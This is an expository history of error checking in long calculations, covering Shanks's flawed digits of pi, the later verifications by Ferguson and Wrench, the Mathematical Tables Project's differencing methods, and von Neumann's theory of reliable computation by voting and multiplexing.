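Nobody counted the digits Shanks wrote, but the number can be estimated from his formula. A calculation to 530 places needs 488 terms of the two series. Extending each term to 609 places takes 79 more digits, or about 38,500 in all. The extension also needs another 74 terms, of about 40 digits each. Shanks therefore wrote roughly 41,000 digits for the 1853 extension. He made at least four mistakes in it, or five if the wrong digit in place 533 was a separate slip. By this estimate, about one digit in 10,000 was wrong, and his half-success length was about 7,000 digits.

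This rate is per finished digit, not per step. Each digit of a long division takes a multiplication and a subtraction, while the 8s in a repeating decimal take almost no work. The rate is also measured after checking, if MacTutor is right that Shanks calculated in the mornings and checked his work in the afternoons.

The calculation of the first 530 places contains about 129,000 digits by the same reckoning. If Shanks had made mistakes as often there as in the extension, he would have left about a dozen, but he left none that affected the result beyond the final rounding. Comparison with Rutherford explains part of this, since both men would have rechecked their figures if they had disagreed anywhere in the first 440 places.

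The 90 places after Rutherford's 440 make a fairer comparison. Computing them took about 40,000 digits, about as many as the extension, and Shanks got them right without Rutherford's figures to check against. If four slips fell at random across these two equal stretches, all four would land in the later one about one time in sixteen. This suggests, but does not prove, that Shanks had become less careful. Hayes wonders whether he was hurrying to get the book to its subscribers, or whether his eyesight was failing at 41. Haste is plausible, because Shanks added the extra digits while the book was at the printer's.

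If Shanks was hurrying, his error rate varied. Using the same method, he could produce 40,000 correct digits and then make two mistakes within three places of each other. Multiplying his average error rate by the length of the job would have poorly predicted the number of mistakes in either stretch.

### Ninety years without a check

An independent calculation published in 1854 confirmed the first 500 places but stopped 28 places short of the first wrong digit. According to the editorial notes in *A New Approximation to π*, nobody seems to have checked the later places until 1945.

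There was little reason to go further, because the 600th decimal of pi, unlike a logarithm, was no use to anyone. Shanks himself wrote that the work would add little to his fame as a mathematician, "though it might as a Computer". People repeated his figures without using them, and when Ferguson announced his discovery, TIME reported that the world had accepted them "with unquestioning awe". The correction also spread slowly. *Shanks, Ferguson and π* (1971) noted that several recent books still credited Shanks with 707 places and did not mention the mistake.

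Augustus De Morgan counted how often each digit occurred in Shanks's 608 figures (the initial 3 and 607 decimals). He expected each to appear about 61 times but found only 44 sevens. He joked that 7, the mystic number, was being treated unfairly, and put the odds against so large a departure at 45 to 1.

De Morgan's remarks on the sevens do not accuse Shanks of a mistake, although Gizmodo's *When it comes to calculating pi, two wrongs might make a right* describes him as having found Shanks's work faulty. The shortage of sevens would also have been bad evidence of a mistake. The correct first 527 decimals of pi contain only 37 sevens, where about 53 would be expected, so nearly all of the shortage is in the part Shanks got right. His 80 wrong digits contain 7 sevens, close to the expected 8. De Morgan also picked out the most unusual of the ten digits after seeing all the counts. The chance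 that at least one digit would stray so far is nearer one in five than one in 46.

### Ferguson, Smith and Wrench

Ferguson, of the Royal Naval College, began his calculation in 1944 or 1945 (accounts differ), using a mechanical desk calculator and a formula with three arctangents:

π/4 = 3 arctan(1/4) + arctan(1/20) + arctan(1/1985)

Ferguson's result disagreed with Shanks's at the 528th decimal, and the disagreement remained after Ferguson rechecked his own work. This alone did not show which of them was wrong, but by January 1946 Ferguson had found a missing zero in Shanks's calculation that accounted for Shanks's digits.

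He checked his work at almost every step. To get each new power of 1/4, he divided the previous one by 16, then multiplied the result by 4,096 and compared it with the power three steps earlier. He divided the new power by the odd number the series required, then multiplied back to see whether he recovered the power. After copying the result onto the sheet for the final addition, he multiplied the copied figures back as well.

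Shanks would have caught his first slip, whether he made it in dividing or in copying, if he had multiplied the quotient by the divisor, 497. The correct digits from the 531st place, read as the decimal 0.04828..., give 24, which is the remainder they came from, while Shanks's digits, 0.48289..., give 240. Rereading the figures is a weaker check, because a missing zero is hard to notice in a string of random-looking digits.

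Multiplying back cannot reveal an omitted term or a mistake in the final addition. Ferguson had another check for two of his three arctangents. The arctangents of 1/20 and 1/1985 add up to the arctangent of 5/99. He calculated that value separately, and it agreed with their sum to 710 places.

Meanwhile R. C. Archibald, who edited the journal *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, had asked John W. Wrench in Washington to recalculate pi using Machin's formula. Wrench worked with Levi B. Smith of Talbotton, Georgia, who had been calculating arctan(1/239) since November 1940 and had reached 820 places by February 1944.

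Smith obtained each term from the one before, so a mistake in one would have spoiled all that followed. He and Wrench checked the figures by remainders every hundred decimal places. This check works because the product of two numbers, when divided by some fixed number, leaves the same remainder as the product of their remainders. For division by 11, the remainder can be found by alternately adding and subtracting a number's digits, starting from the last, and adding 11 if the result is negative. For 47 this gives 7 − 4 = 3, and for 23 it gives 3 − 2 = 1, so their product should leave 3 × 1 = 3. The product is 1,081, and 1 − 8 + 0 − 1 = −8, which becomes 3 when 11 is added. Someone who had written 1,181 by mistake would get 4 and know there was an error.

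Smith and Wrench used 10^10 + 1 in place of 11, which works the same way but with blocks of ten digits instead of single digits. Any single wrong digit changes the remainder, and the check would miss an error of random size only about once in ten billion times. It takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

Wrench's part, arctan(1/5), was less independent of Shanks's work. He checked the terms that Shanks had printed to 530 places and extended them to 850. He made a new table of powers of 2, from which the powers of 1/5 follow by moving the decimal point, and found no discrepancies when he compared it with two older tables, one of them Shanks's. For the higher powers he also used a theorem that predicts certain remainders. For instance, 2^29 must leave 2 when divided by 29. The later digits of each term came from repeating decimals. In many of these, the two halves of the repeating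 part add up to a string of nines, which gave him a check. For example, the repeating part of 1/7 is 142857, and 142 and 857 add up to 999. Where the repeating part had an odd number of digits, this check was impossible, so he did the machine calculation twice, as he also did for the final addition.

By January 1947 Wrench had calculated pi to 808 places and Ferguson to 710, and the two values agreed as far as Ferguson's went. They were very unlikely to have made the same error, because they used different formulas and their intermediate figures were almost entirely different. In the chi Cephei case, by contrast, three people had gone through the same calculation and made the same mistake.

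Only Wrench and Smith had calculated the last 98 places, and some of them were wrong. In the conclusion of *A New Approximation to π*, Ferguson and Wrench (1948) reported that Ferguson had extended his calculation to 812 places and found errors in Wrench's work. Wrench had independently found another. They had to change twelve digits of pi, the first in the 723rd place, 13 places beyond where the two calculations had stopped overlapping. All the errors were in arctan(1/5), which Wrench had checked partly by doing the same machine work twice. Smith's arctan(1/239), which had remainder checks, needed no correction in 811 places. One pair of calculations is not enough to rank the two kinds of check.

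Wrench again used a second formula as a check in 1961, when he and Daniel Shanks computed pi to 100,000 decimals on an electronic computer. The first run took eight hours. The check reused two of its results and took less than four and a half hours. The two values agreed to only 70,695 places, and Shanks and Wrench then found the machine's error.

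## The Mathematical Tables Project, 1938 to 1948

William Shanks, Ferguson and Wrench planned their own calculations and did most of the arithmetic and checking themselves. At the Mathematical Tables Project, different people did these jobs. The project opened in New York in January 1938 under the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a New Deal agency that created work for the unemployed. At its peak it had about 450 human computers, few of whom knew much mathematics.

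Roegel (2017) explains in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* that the project aimed less to finish tables quickly than to keep people busy with something useful. The US National Security Agency's short history, *The Mathematical Tables Project*, gives this as the reason for working with pencil and paper when desk calculators were already fairly common. In 1940, half of the project's 300 or more computers still used pencil and paper, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

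Many scientists expected little of the project. David Alan Grier tells its story in his book *When Computers Were Human* and in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, written for the Mathematical Association of America. In the latter, he recounts how one member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that mathematicians are successful people and the poor are not, so the poor are not scientists.

### Work that needed only addition

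Arnold Lowan, who taught mathematics and physics, ran the project. He met its mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, when she took his evening class on relativity. She had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell but no prospect of a job in the subject. She had also spent fourteen years in clerical work and had managed the office of a hat-making business. Ida Rhodes, a mathematician who had supported herself as a nurse, was Blanch's closest assistant.

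Blanch sent her staff to New York's university and engineering libraries to find calculation methods, then turned them into worksheets. According to *Prehistory*, a history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most of the human computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two divided.

Many of the computers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall listed the rules that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had to add a black number to a red one handed the sheet to Group 2, which did subtraction. For example, given a black 47 and a red 23, Group 2 would subtract 23 from 47 and write 24 in black.

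This rule removed one of the mistakes that several people can make alike, adding out of habit where a minus sign calls for subtraction. With the colours, nobody in the adding group had to interpret a minus sign.

As Rankin describes in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, the worksheets let computers check one another's figures before floor supervisors, and finally Blanch, reviewed them. The project's leaders used a few second-hand adding machines to work out starting values and verify results. Rhodes spent much of the day looking after workers with tuberculosis, polio or epilepsy, so she and Blanch began their own work in the evening, after everyone else had gone home.

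### Why Blanch did not rely on repetition

Grier's article for the MAA reports that Blanch soon learned what applied mathematicians had long known, that different people who use the same technique on the same calculation are likely to make the same mistakes. This had happened with chi Cephei. Blanch had hundreds of people to keep busy and could easily have had two or three of them calculate every number, but they might all have made the same mistake. Worksheets could make this more likely, since everyone might misread a badly worded instruction in the same way.

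She relied instead on differencing, which compares an entry with its neighbours rather than with another person's calculation of the same entry. Even if two people get the same wrong number, it does not fit between the numbers above and below it.

For example, the table below lists the cubes of the whole numbers, but with the cube of 6 written as 226 instead of 216. As with Lardner's fourth powers, each difference is the number to its left minus the one above that number. In a correct table of cubes, every third difference is 6.

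| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Departure from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 226 | 101 | 40 | 16 | +10 |
| 7 | 343 | 117 | 16 | −24 | −30 |
| 8 | 512 | 169 | 52 | 36 | +30 |
| 9 | 729 | 217 | 48 | −4 | −10 |
| 10 | 1000 | 271 | 54 | 6 | 0 |

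If a table of cubes lists 226 instead of 216, the step up to that entry is 10 too large and the step after it is 10 too small. Subtracting again turns these errors of +10 and −10 into +10, −20, +10, and subtracting once more gives +10, −30, +30, −10, which is the original error multiplied by 1, −3, 3, −1. The pattern starts in the row with the mistake, and its first number is the size of the mistake, so a checker could correct the entry without knowing what a cube is.

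Logarithms and sines are not polynomials like the cubes, so their differences never become exactly constant. But if the entries are close enough together, the differences shrink to almost nothing after a few subtractions, and an error stands out just as well. Blanch told a 1948 meeting on scientific computation that with a high enough difference "you can generally detect the errors by the difference pattern" (IBM, *Proceedings Scientific Computation Forum 1948*, 1950). By then her staff were taking sixth differences on punched-card accounting machines and could pull out the card with the mistake.

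### A small error behind a large one

At the same meeting, Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed part of a table he had checked by machine. Its entries were about 7.5 million in units of the last decimal place. The fourth differences of a correct table would have been close to zero, and an isolated error adds its own size times 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 to five successive differences. Verzuh said two errors were quite evident, presumably those of about 90 and 1,012 units. Subtracting the larger error's pattern from his printed figures shows a third error.

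| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verzuh's fourth differences | 1,011 | −4,048 | 6,077 | −4,070 | 1,047 | −25 | 8 |
| Effect of an error of 1,012 | 1,012 | −4,048 | 6,072 | −4,048 | 1,012 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder | −1 | 0 | 5 | −22 | 35 | −25 | 8 |
| Effect of an error of 6, two entries later | 0 | 0 | 6 | −24 | 36 | −24 | 6 |

The last two rows agree to within 2 units, which rounding can explain. Someone had evidently entered a number ending in 8736 instead of 8730. This error did appear in the differences, but a person glancing down the column would probably have attributed the whole disturbance to the larger error beside it. The safe course is to correct the larger error and take the differences again.

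### What differencing misses

Differencing tests whether a table is smooth, so it cannot detect a smooth error. Suppose someone misreads the instructions and adds the square of each number to its cube. The table then begins 2, 12, 36, 80, 150. Every entry is wrong, but all the third differences are still 6. A wrong constant or formula in the worksheet can go undetected in the same way. The method is therefore much better at catching the computers' mistakes than those of the mathematicians who wrote their instructions.

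Catching a mistake in the plan requires calculating the values another way. The project's staff did this for their tables of the radiation that hot bodies give off. According to a review in the July 1943 instalment of *Recent Mathematical Tables*, they calculated the values from series and checked them by numerical integration, which adds up the area under a curve in small pieces.

Differencing can also miss errors in the last digit. Rounding alone can put each entry in a table off by up to half a unit in that digit. In a third difference, these rounding errors can add up to (1 + 3 + 3 + 1)/2 = 4 units. A mistake of one unit changes a third difference by at most 3 units, so it can be mistaken for rounding. Higher differences don't help, because they magnify the rounding errors too.

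A large error may also leave only a small trace if the computers built the table by addition. In Lardner's table of fourth powers, a slip of 1 in a third difference grew to 161,700 within a hundred lines, yet anyone who differenced the finished table would see only a single 25 in a column of 24s. An error of that size in a single entry would have produced differences in the hundreds of thousands. In a table of rounded values, rounding errors could hide even the 25.

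Differencing a worksheet does not catch errors that people make later when copying or printing it. The project therefore also differenced its final manuscripts, and published photographs of them so that no one had to set the figures in type. At the 1948 meeting Milton Abramowitz, one of its mathematicians, reported that a typewriter controlled by punched cards had made one error in 35,000 ten-digit numbers. He considered this very accurate, but added that "for a table maker there is no compromise with perfection". At that rate, a table of 100,000 numbers would contain about three typing errors.

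### The natural logarithms of 1941

The project used these methods together in its four-volume table of natural logarithms (ln), which are logarithms to the base e, about 2.718. The first two volumes gave the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999 to sixteen decimal places. The other two covered the numbers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.0001.

The staff started from a table that Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, had spent six years calculating in the eighteenth century. It gave the 48-place logarithms of the first 2,200 whole numbers, and of the primes and some other numbers up to 10,009. Most of the remaining entries needed only one addition. For instance, ln 20,018 is ln 2 + ln 10,009.

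That left about 8,400 primes above 10,009, which have no smaller factors. For these the staff used a formula that Roegel derives:

ln n = [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)]/2 + 1/(2n² − 1) + ...

The numbers on either side of a prime are even, so their logarithms can be found by adding those of smaller numbers. The fraction corrects for the slight curve of the logarithm between them. For n = 11, the average of ln 10 and ln 12 is 2.393746, and adding 1/241, or 0.004149, gives 2.397895, correct to six places. For primes above 10,009, the next term of the series is less than one unit in the 25th decimal place, so the staff could ignore it.

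The computers worked to 20 places and differenced the results, then rounded them to 16 places and differenced them again. Roegel expects that a few of the 20-place values were still off by one unit in the last place, an error differencing can miss. Such an error would rarely have mattered, because it changes the 16th place only if the last four digits fall exactly where rounding switches from down to up, which happens about one time in 10,000.

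The project built on Wolfram's table, so it risked spreading his errors. It found thirteen wrong logarithms in the table, and Roegel attributes most or all of them to misprints. One was the logarithm of 829. Undetected, that error could have entered the logarithms of all 119 other multiples of 829 below 100,000. But these entries are 829 lines apart, so each error would have looked isolated and shown up in the differences. Differencing would also have exposed many of the errors that publishers had copied from Vlacq.

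The staff calculated the last two volumes from the first two by subtracting ln 10,000 from each entry. For example, ln 0.2805 is ln 2,805 minus ln 10,000. A slightly wrong value for ln 10,000 would have shifted every entry by the same amount and left the differences between entries unchanged. So the staff also added the entries in groups of ten. Each total in the whole-number volumes had to exceed the matching total in the decimal volumes by ten times ln 10,000, or about 92.1034. This tested ten entries with one comparison, though it could not detect two errors that cancelled out or two entries that had changed places.

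The final test compared the project's natural logarithms with the common (base 10) logarithms that Alexander Thompson was publishing to 20 places. Multiplying a common logarithm by ln 10 converts it to a natural one. The staff added Thompson's values in groups of ten before multiplying, so they needed only one multiplication for every ten entries. They checked the numbers from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 30,000 to 100,000, as Thompson had not yet published the logarithms between those ranges. They found no errors in either table.

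About 80,000 entries passed this test. If the true rate had been one error in 27,000 entries, that many entries would have been free of errors only about one time in twenty, so the rate was probably lower. Sang had found an error in about one of every 240 logarithms he checked in Vlacq's table. The project's comparison is also stronger evidence than the agreement between de Prony's two sets of manuscripts, because Thompson had not adjusted his figures to match those from New York.

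### How many errors got through

The NSA's history says that "few, if any, errors were ever found" in the project's publications. The project's log tables support this, but "if any" is wrong for its work as a whole. *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation* (1943), the National Research Council journal that Archibald edited, printed numbered notices of errors in published tables. About seventy notices appeared between 1943 and 1945, and ten of them concerned the project. These ten prove that errors existed but not that they were common, because a notice could cover a single misprint or a whole page of wrong figures, and widely used tables get more scrutiny.

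Reviewers still thought well of the work. In *Recent Mathematical Tables* (1943), Archibald described how the staff had checked their 1940 table of sines and cosines, and said the checks inclined him to believe their statement that it was free from error. He did not report recalculating any entries, so he was judging the procedure.

The same reviews report many errors in other tables of the period. Emma Gifford's table of sines for every second of arc, first published in 1914, contained nearly 1,280 known errors in about 324,000 entries. That is roughly one in 250, almost the same rate as Sang found in Vlacq. A Japanese professor's tables of 1926 had more than 1,500 errors, not counting those in the last figure. Robert Benson, who published a table of trigonometric functions in 1927, admitted that he had copied most of his tangents from another book because he was anxious to finish "a very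 monotonous labor". A rival found 150 errors in the tangents, all of one unit in the last place. Benson left these errors in his third edition because he thought they were not worth the cost of correcting.

The best test of which errors differencing misses comes from another WPA project, in Philadelphia. Its workers took most of their sines from Gifford's faulty table, then checked them by differencing and by adding up rows and columns. Leslie Comrie, a leading British table-maker, later compared a ninth of the entries with a more accurate German table. The only errors he found were of one unit in the last figure. The checks had removed Gifford's large errors but missed the small ones, as expected from the arithmetic of rounding.

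Small errors of this kind were common elsewhere too. A notice in *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943) lists at least 53 wrong last figures on one page of a statistics textbook and suggests that its four-page table may contain about 200.

These figures don't show how often the New York computers made mistakes, because their work was checked before publication. They could have made thousands of mistakes in the logarithms that were corrected before the books came out.

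### Unskilled computers and a skilled plan

Grier (1998) writes in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* that earlier computing groups had mostly employed well-educated assistants who could work independently, whereas the Mathematical Tables Project mass-produced calculations with unskilled labour. De Prony had tried something similar on a much smaller scale. In the New York project, a dozen mathematicians planned the work of 450 people.

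The computers did not need to know what they were calculating. During the Second World War the project took on secret military work, and Blanch removed any physical descriptions, units or assumptions that might have let the staff guess the problem. According to NIST, the computers unknowingly did calculations for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Their work resembled Turing's picture of a person following a table of rules, except that the project was also organised to catch slips.

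The people who designed the checks understood the mathematics. A computer who could only add could compute differences and learn to spot the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1, but the designer had to know that differences would expose errors, how far apart the entries could be, and how many extra decimals to carry. The designer did not always need a degree. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Mary Clem, a computer who had only finished high school, invented her own "zero checks" for detecting errors at a statistical laboratory in Iowa.

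Writing the plan could also take more work than doing the calculation. According to a reader's review on Slashdot of Grier's book, Blanch solved some problems herself when that seemed easier than breaking them down for her computers, including a calculation for the physicist Hans Bethe's theory of how the sun evolves. One plan served for an enormous number of similar steps in a table of 100,000 logarithms, but Blanch had much less reason to write instructions for hundreds of people when a problem needed solving only once.

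The WPA closed on 1 February 1943. *Queries—Replies* (1943) reports that the project had by then shrunk to 250 computers, and that two government offices had taken on 47 of its members. A smaller group continued working in New York until 1948. John von Neumann, who used the project to test methods of linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits), argued that its mathematicians would be hard to replace.

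## Von Neumann's theory of reliable computation from unreliable parts, 1952 onwards

In his 1822 open letter seeking support for the difference engine, Babbage wrote that the machine would correct any small error "as soon as it is produced", so that small errors could not add up to a wrong figure. Suppose a wheel that should stop at 7 stops at 7.1, and each later movement pushes it another tenth too far. After a few more movements it will be nearer to 8 than to 7. If the machine moves every wheel back to the nearest whole digit after each movement, the wheel will stay at 7.

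In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argued that unlimited computation requires error correction of this kind. A reader's blog post, *Error Correction is the Beginning of Infinity* (2012), summarises the argument. An analogue computer, such as a slide rule, represents numbers by continuous quantities, which heat and other disturbances shift slightly during a calculation. If a slide rule reads a tenth of a per cent too high every time, the result of 1,000 multiplications will be about 2.7 times the correct value. A digital computer uses only separate values, so when a signal drifts, the computer can restore it to the nearest one. Times Higher Education's review of the book connects Deutsch's stress on learning from mistakes with the philosopher Karl Popper.

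Written figures are digital too. A clerk who copies an untidy 7 writes a fresh 7, so the untidiness isn't passed on. But this correction works only for small deviations. If a wheel drifts from 7 to 7.6, the machine will move it to 8. Similarly, a clerk who misreads an untidy 7 as a 1 will write a clear 1, and nothing about the new figure will show that it is wrong. Deutsch (2008) writes in *What is Computation?* that the validity of every proof depends on our being right about how some physical object behaves, whether a computer, ink and paper, or a brain.

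### A vote in which the voters also fail

Von Neumann showed how to correct whole slips in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the notes of five lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology. He imagined a machine made of gates, components that take in a few signals, each 0 or 1, and give out one. Each gate gives the wrong output with the same probability p, independently of the others. A gate is like a clerk who reads two or three figures, applies one rule and writes down the answer.

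Von Neumann first worked out what happens without correction when a gate repeatedly passes a stored signal back to itself. If the gate has a chance p of making an error on each pass, the chance that the signal is still right after s passes is ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^s. When p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 57 per cent after 1,000 passes, and it keeps getting closer to 50 per cent, where the signal is unrelated to the original. Von Neumann considered this a worse problem than wrong answers as such.

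His remedy was to run three copies of the same computation and feed their results to a majority gate, which gives out whichever value at least two of its three inputs have. Let r be the chance that any one copy is wrong. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3r^2(1 − r), and all three with probability r^3, so the majority is wrong with probability 3r^2 − 2r^3. The majority gate itself also fails with probability p, which turns a right majority into a wrong output or the reverse. The chance of error after the vote is therefore

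p + (1 − 2p)(3r^2 − 2r^3).

Suppose that p, the chance that a voting gate fails, is 1 in 100, and that each copy is wrong one time in five. Repeated rounds of voting, each using three independent copies of the previous round, reduce the error from 20 per cent to 11.2, 4.4, 1.6 and 1.1 per cent, and it settles just above 1 per cent. If p is 1 in 5, voting increases an error of 10 per cent to 21.7, 27.2 and 30.9 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent. The threshold between the two cases is p = 1/6. Even below this threshold, the error never falls below p, because the last gate can fail.

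Voting protects results but does not compute anything new. A gate that combines three different signals has no majority to rely on, and an error in any one of them may spoil its output. Von Neumann assumed the worst case, in which the errors of all three inputs add up, and alternated votes with computing gates. In this construction, the votes remove at least as much error as the computing gates add only if p is below about 0.0073, or 1 in 137. If p is 0.0041, for example, the error settles at 2 per cent however long the computation is.

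This proved that errors need not accumulate, but the method requires an absurd number of gates. Each further step in the longest chain of gates requires three copies of everything before it. A chain of 160 steps would need 3^160 gates, or about 2 × 10^76, which von Neumann said was slightly more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

### Restoring agreement after every stage

Von Neumann's second construction, which he called multiplexing, keeps all the copies side by side throughout. It replaces every wire in the machine with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal.

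In a version of von Neumann's scheme with clerks instead of wires, each of N clerks would have a copy of every number. To add two numbers, each clerk adds his own copies. If 3 per cent of the copies of the first number are wrong and 4 per cent of the second, about 7 per cent of the sums will be wrong, plus any new slips. Without correction, the proportion would rise with every step until the copies were worthless. So after each step somebody shuffles the results and hands every clerk three of them, and the clerk writes down the value that at least two of them share. This reduces a proportion r of wrong results to 3r^2 − 2r^3, so 7 per cent becomes 1.4 per cent, again plus new slips.

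No single clerk can spoil this arrangement, because a bad vote makes only one more of the N copies wrong. The last-gate problem returns only when someone reads the answer.

The shuffling matters because three clerks who always compared their figures would agree after the first comparison. From then on they would share any error, and voting could not correct it. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling it is possible that "the machine remembers its mistakes". He suggested a particular way to shuffle the wires but did not prove it would work.

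### The price of a longer computation

Von Neumann calculated how large the bundles must be for a machine made entirely of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Two restoring layers follow each computing layer. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires carry 1, and as 0 if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between is a malfunction. This design tolerates error rates up to 0.0107. The table gives his results for p = 0.005, along with later corrections by Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010.

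| Wires in each bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation (von Neumann) | Recalculated by Godfrey |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^−2 | 3.0 × 10^−2 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^−6 | 6.1 × 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 2.9 × 10^−10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^−19 | 9.2 × 10^−19 |

Godfrey attributed the differences to a mistake in von Neumann's approximate formula. They could also come from rounding, because if a constant printed as 0.062 were actually 0.0628, it would give both of the formula's numbers. Godfrey also found that the first published version, from 1956, introduced several errors into the diagrams, and that a 1963 reprint reused those diagrams.

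The method is feasible because, in either column, adding about 1,200 wires to each bundle makes a malfunction ten times less likely, whatever the starting point. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, that was to run for eight hours between errors. The tubes would perform about 1.4 × 10^13 operations in that time, which would require bundles of about 14,000 wires. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Doubling the length of the computation would add only about 350 wires to each bundle.

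The redundancy per step therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Von Neumann argued for this and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it, according to Tan, Ho and Chuang's *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2024). The bundles in von Neumann's examples are so large because an error rate of 0.005 is nearly half of what the design can tolerate. Much smaller groups are enough when p is well below the limit.

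Correction also takes time. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010) points out that the restoring gates lengthen the chain from input to output. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, proved that wherever reliable computation is possible, the chain needs to be longer only by a constant factor. A large enough staff could therefore finish a corrected computation in a fixed multiple of the time that faultless workers would need. One person doing all the copies in turn would need that time multiplied by the number of copies.

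Gács (1986) wrote that reliable computation from unreliable components must use massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. Paper needs less maintenance, because ink does not change while the clerk works on another sheet. But at ten seconds a step and eight hours a day, a trillion steps would take one person about 950,000 years, and over that time someone would have to recopy the old sheets and compare the copies.

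### Exact limits on the error rate

Von Neumann's 0.0073 was a limit on his construction. Others later looked for the noise threshold itself, the error rate below which some arrangement of gates can compute anything reliably and above which none can. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts the results. Hajek and Weller found the threshold for gates with three inputs, which is 1/6, the same rate at which voting in threes stops helping. Evans and Schulman extended this to every odd number of inputs k:

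1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For k = 3 this gives 1/2 − 2/(3 × 2) = 1/6. Five inputs allow an error rate of 23.3 per cent and seven allow 27.1.

Unger settled the case of gates with two inputs, where the threshold is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.86 per cent. He measured how strongly the signal on each wire depends on one chosen input of the whole computation. At or above the threshold, this dependence shrinks on average as the signal passes through gates. Some computations have to pass an input through a great many gates, so their output barely depends on it. The proof is difficult because the dependence can grow at an individual gate. Unger therefore multiplied the dependence by a second quantity, chosen so that the product never grows.

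These thresholds hold for formulas, which are networks where each gate sends its output to only one other gate. An intermediate result that is used twice in a formula therefore has to be computed twice. In a general circuit, several gates can use the same result. Hand computation is like a general circuit, since human computers write down a logarithm once and use it many times.

A formula is a special kind of circuit, so circuits can also compute reliably at any error rate below these thresholds. Less is known about the error rates at which circuits must fail. Evans and Schulman proved that circuits of k-input gates cannot compute reliably at error rates of 1/2 − 1/(2√k) or more, which is 21.1 per cent for three inputs and 14.6 per cent for two. It is therefore undecided whether circuits with three-input gates can compute reliably at error rates from 16.7 to 21.1 per cent. Unger conjectured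 that his two-input threshold holds for circuits too, and in 2020 Shutty and colleagues knew of no kind of gate for which the formula and circuit thresholds differ.

Later constructions also show that accuracy matters most in the voting. Oestereich and Galvão (2018), in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations*, describe a scheme that, like von Neumann's, alternates votes with computing gates. The error rate of the majority gates has to stay below the threshold, but the computing gates may fail at any rate below one half. By analogy, an office should give its most careful people the job of comparing results.

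People usually write with ten digits rather than two symbols, so wrong answers can disagree with each other. Tan and colleagues studied this for errors that are equally likely to produce any of the wrong symbols. With enough voters, reliable computation is possible at any error rate below 90 per cent for ten symbols, compared with 50 per cent for two. With only three voters, extra symbols don't help. The error rate that Tan and colleagues prove tolerable is then 16.7 per cent for two or three symbols and 13.3 per cent for five. They also found that reserving a third symbol to signal an error raises the tolerable rate for two-input gates from 8.86 to 16.7 per cent.

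Shanks left about one wrong digit in 10,000, a rate some seventy times lower than even von Neumann's threshold of 0.0073. If psychologists' measurements of routine work give rates anywhere near this, the threshold is no obstacle to an office of people computing by hand. The assumption that errors are independent is a more serious obstacle.

### A million steps and a trillion steps

Suppose that each person makes a slip in one step out of 1,000, that several people do every step, and that someone takes a faultless vote before they go on. With three people, the vote is wrong with probability 3p^2 − 2p^3, or about 3 in a million. With five, at least three have to slip together. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the probability is about 10p^3, or 1 in 100 million. With nine, it is about 126p^5, or 1 in 10 trillion in round numbers. (These figures assume the worst, that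 people who slip at the same step all write the same wrong answer.)

| People doing each step | Chance that the vote is wrong | No error in a million steps | No error in a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 5% | effectively zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 99% | effectively zero |
| 9 | about 1 in 8 trillion | practically certain | 88% |
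| 11 | about 1 in 2,000 trillion | practically certain | 99.95% |

Each extra pair of people makes a wrong vote about 250 to 300 times less likely. Work that is a million times longer, with a trillion steps instead of a million, therefore needs only four or six more people.

The people doing the calculation have to vote as they go. If nine people each worked through a million steps alone and compared only their final answers, each would have made about 1,000 slips, and almost certainly none of them would have a correct chain of steps that could be chosen by vote.

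The method also tolerates mistakes in the vote. Suppose each person takes his own majority of everyone's results and gets it wrong one time in 1,000. When a step combines two earlier numbers, he may have either number wrong or make a new slip, so his result is wrong about 3 times in 1,000. With thirteen people, the chance that seven or more are wrong on a given step is about 4 in 10^15, so a trillion steps would produce about 0.004 failures on average. Allowing for bad votes therefore requires only a few more workers.

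### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these figures depend on errors being independent. Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, since a gate may fail more often with some inputs than with others, or change with time. He also described a more realistic version in which failures may depend on each other and on the state of the machine, as long as the chance of failure never exceeds a fixed limit in any state. But an error-prone step like the one in the calculation for chi Cephei, where three people made the same mistake, breaks even this rule, because the chance of failure at that step was far above its average.

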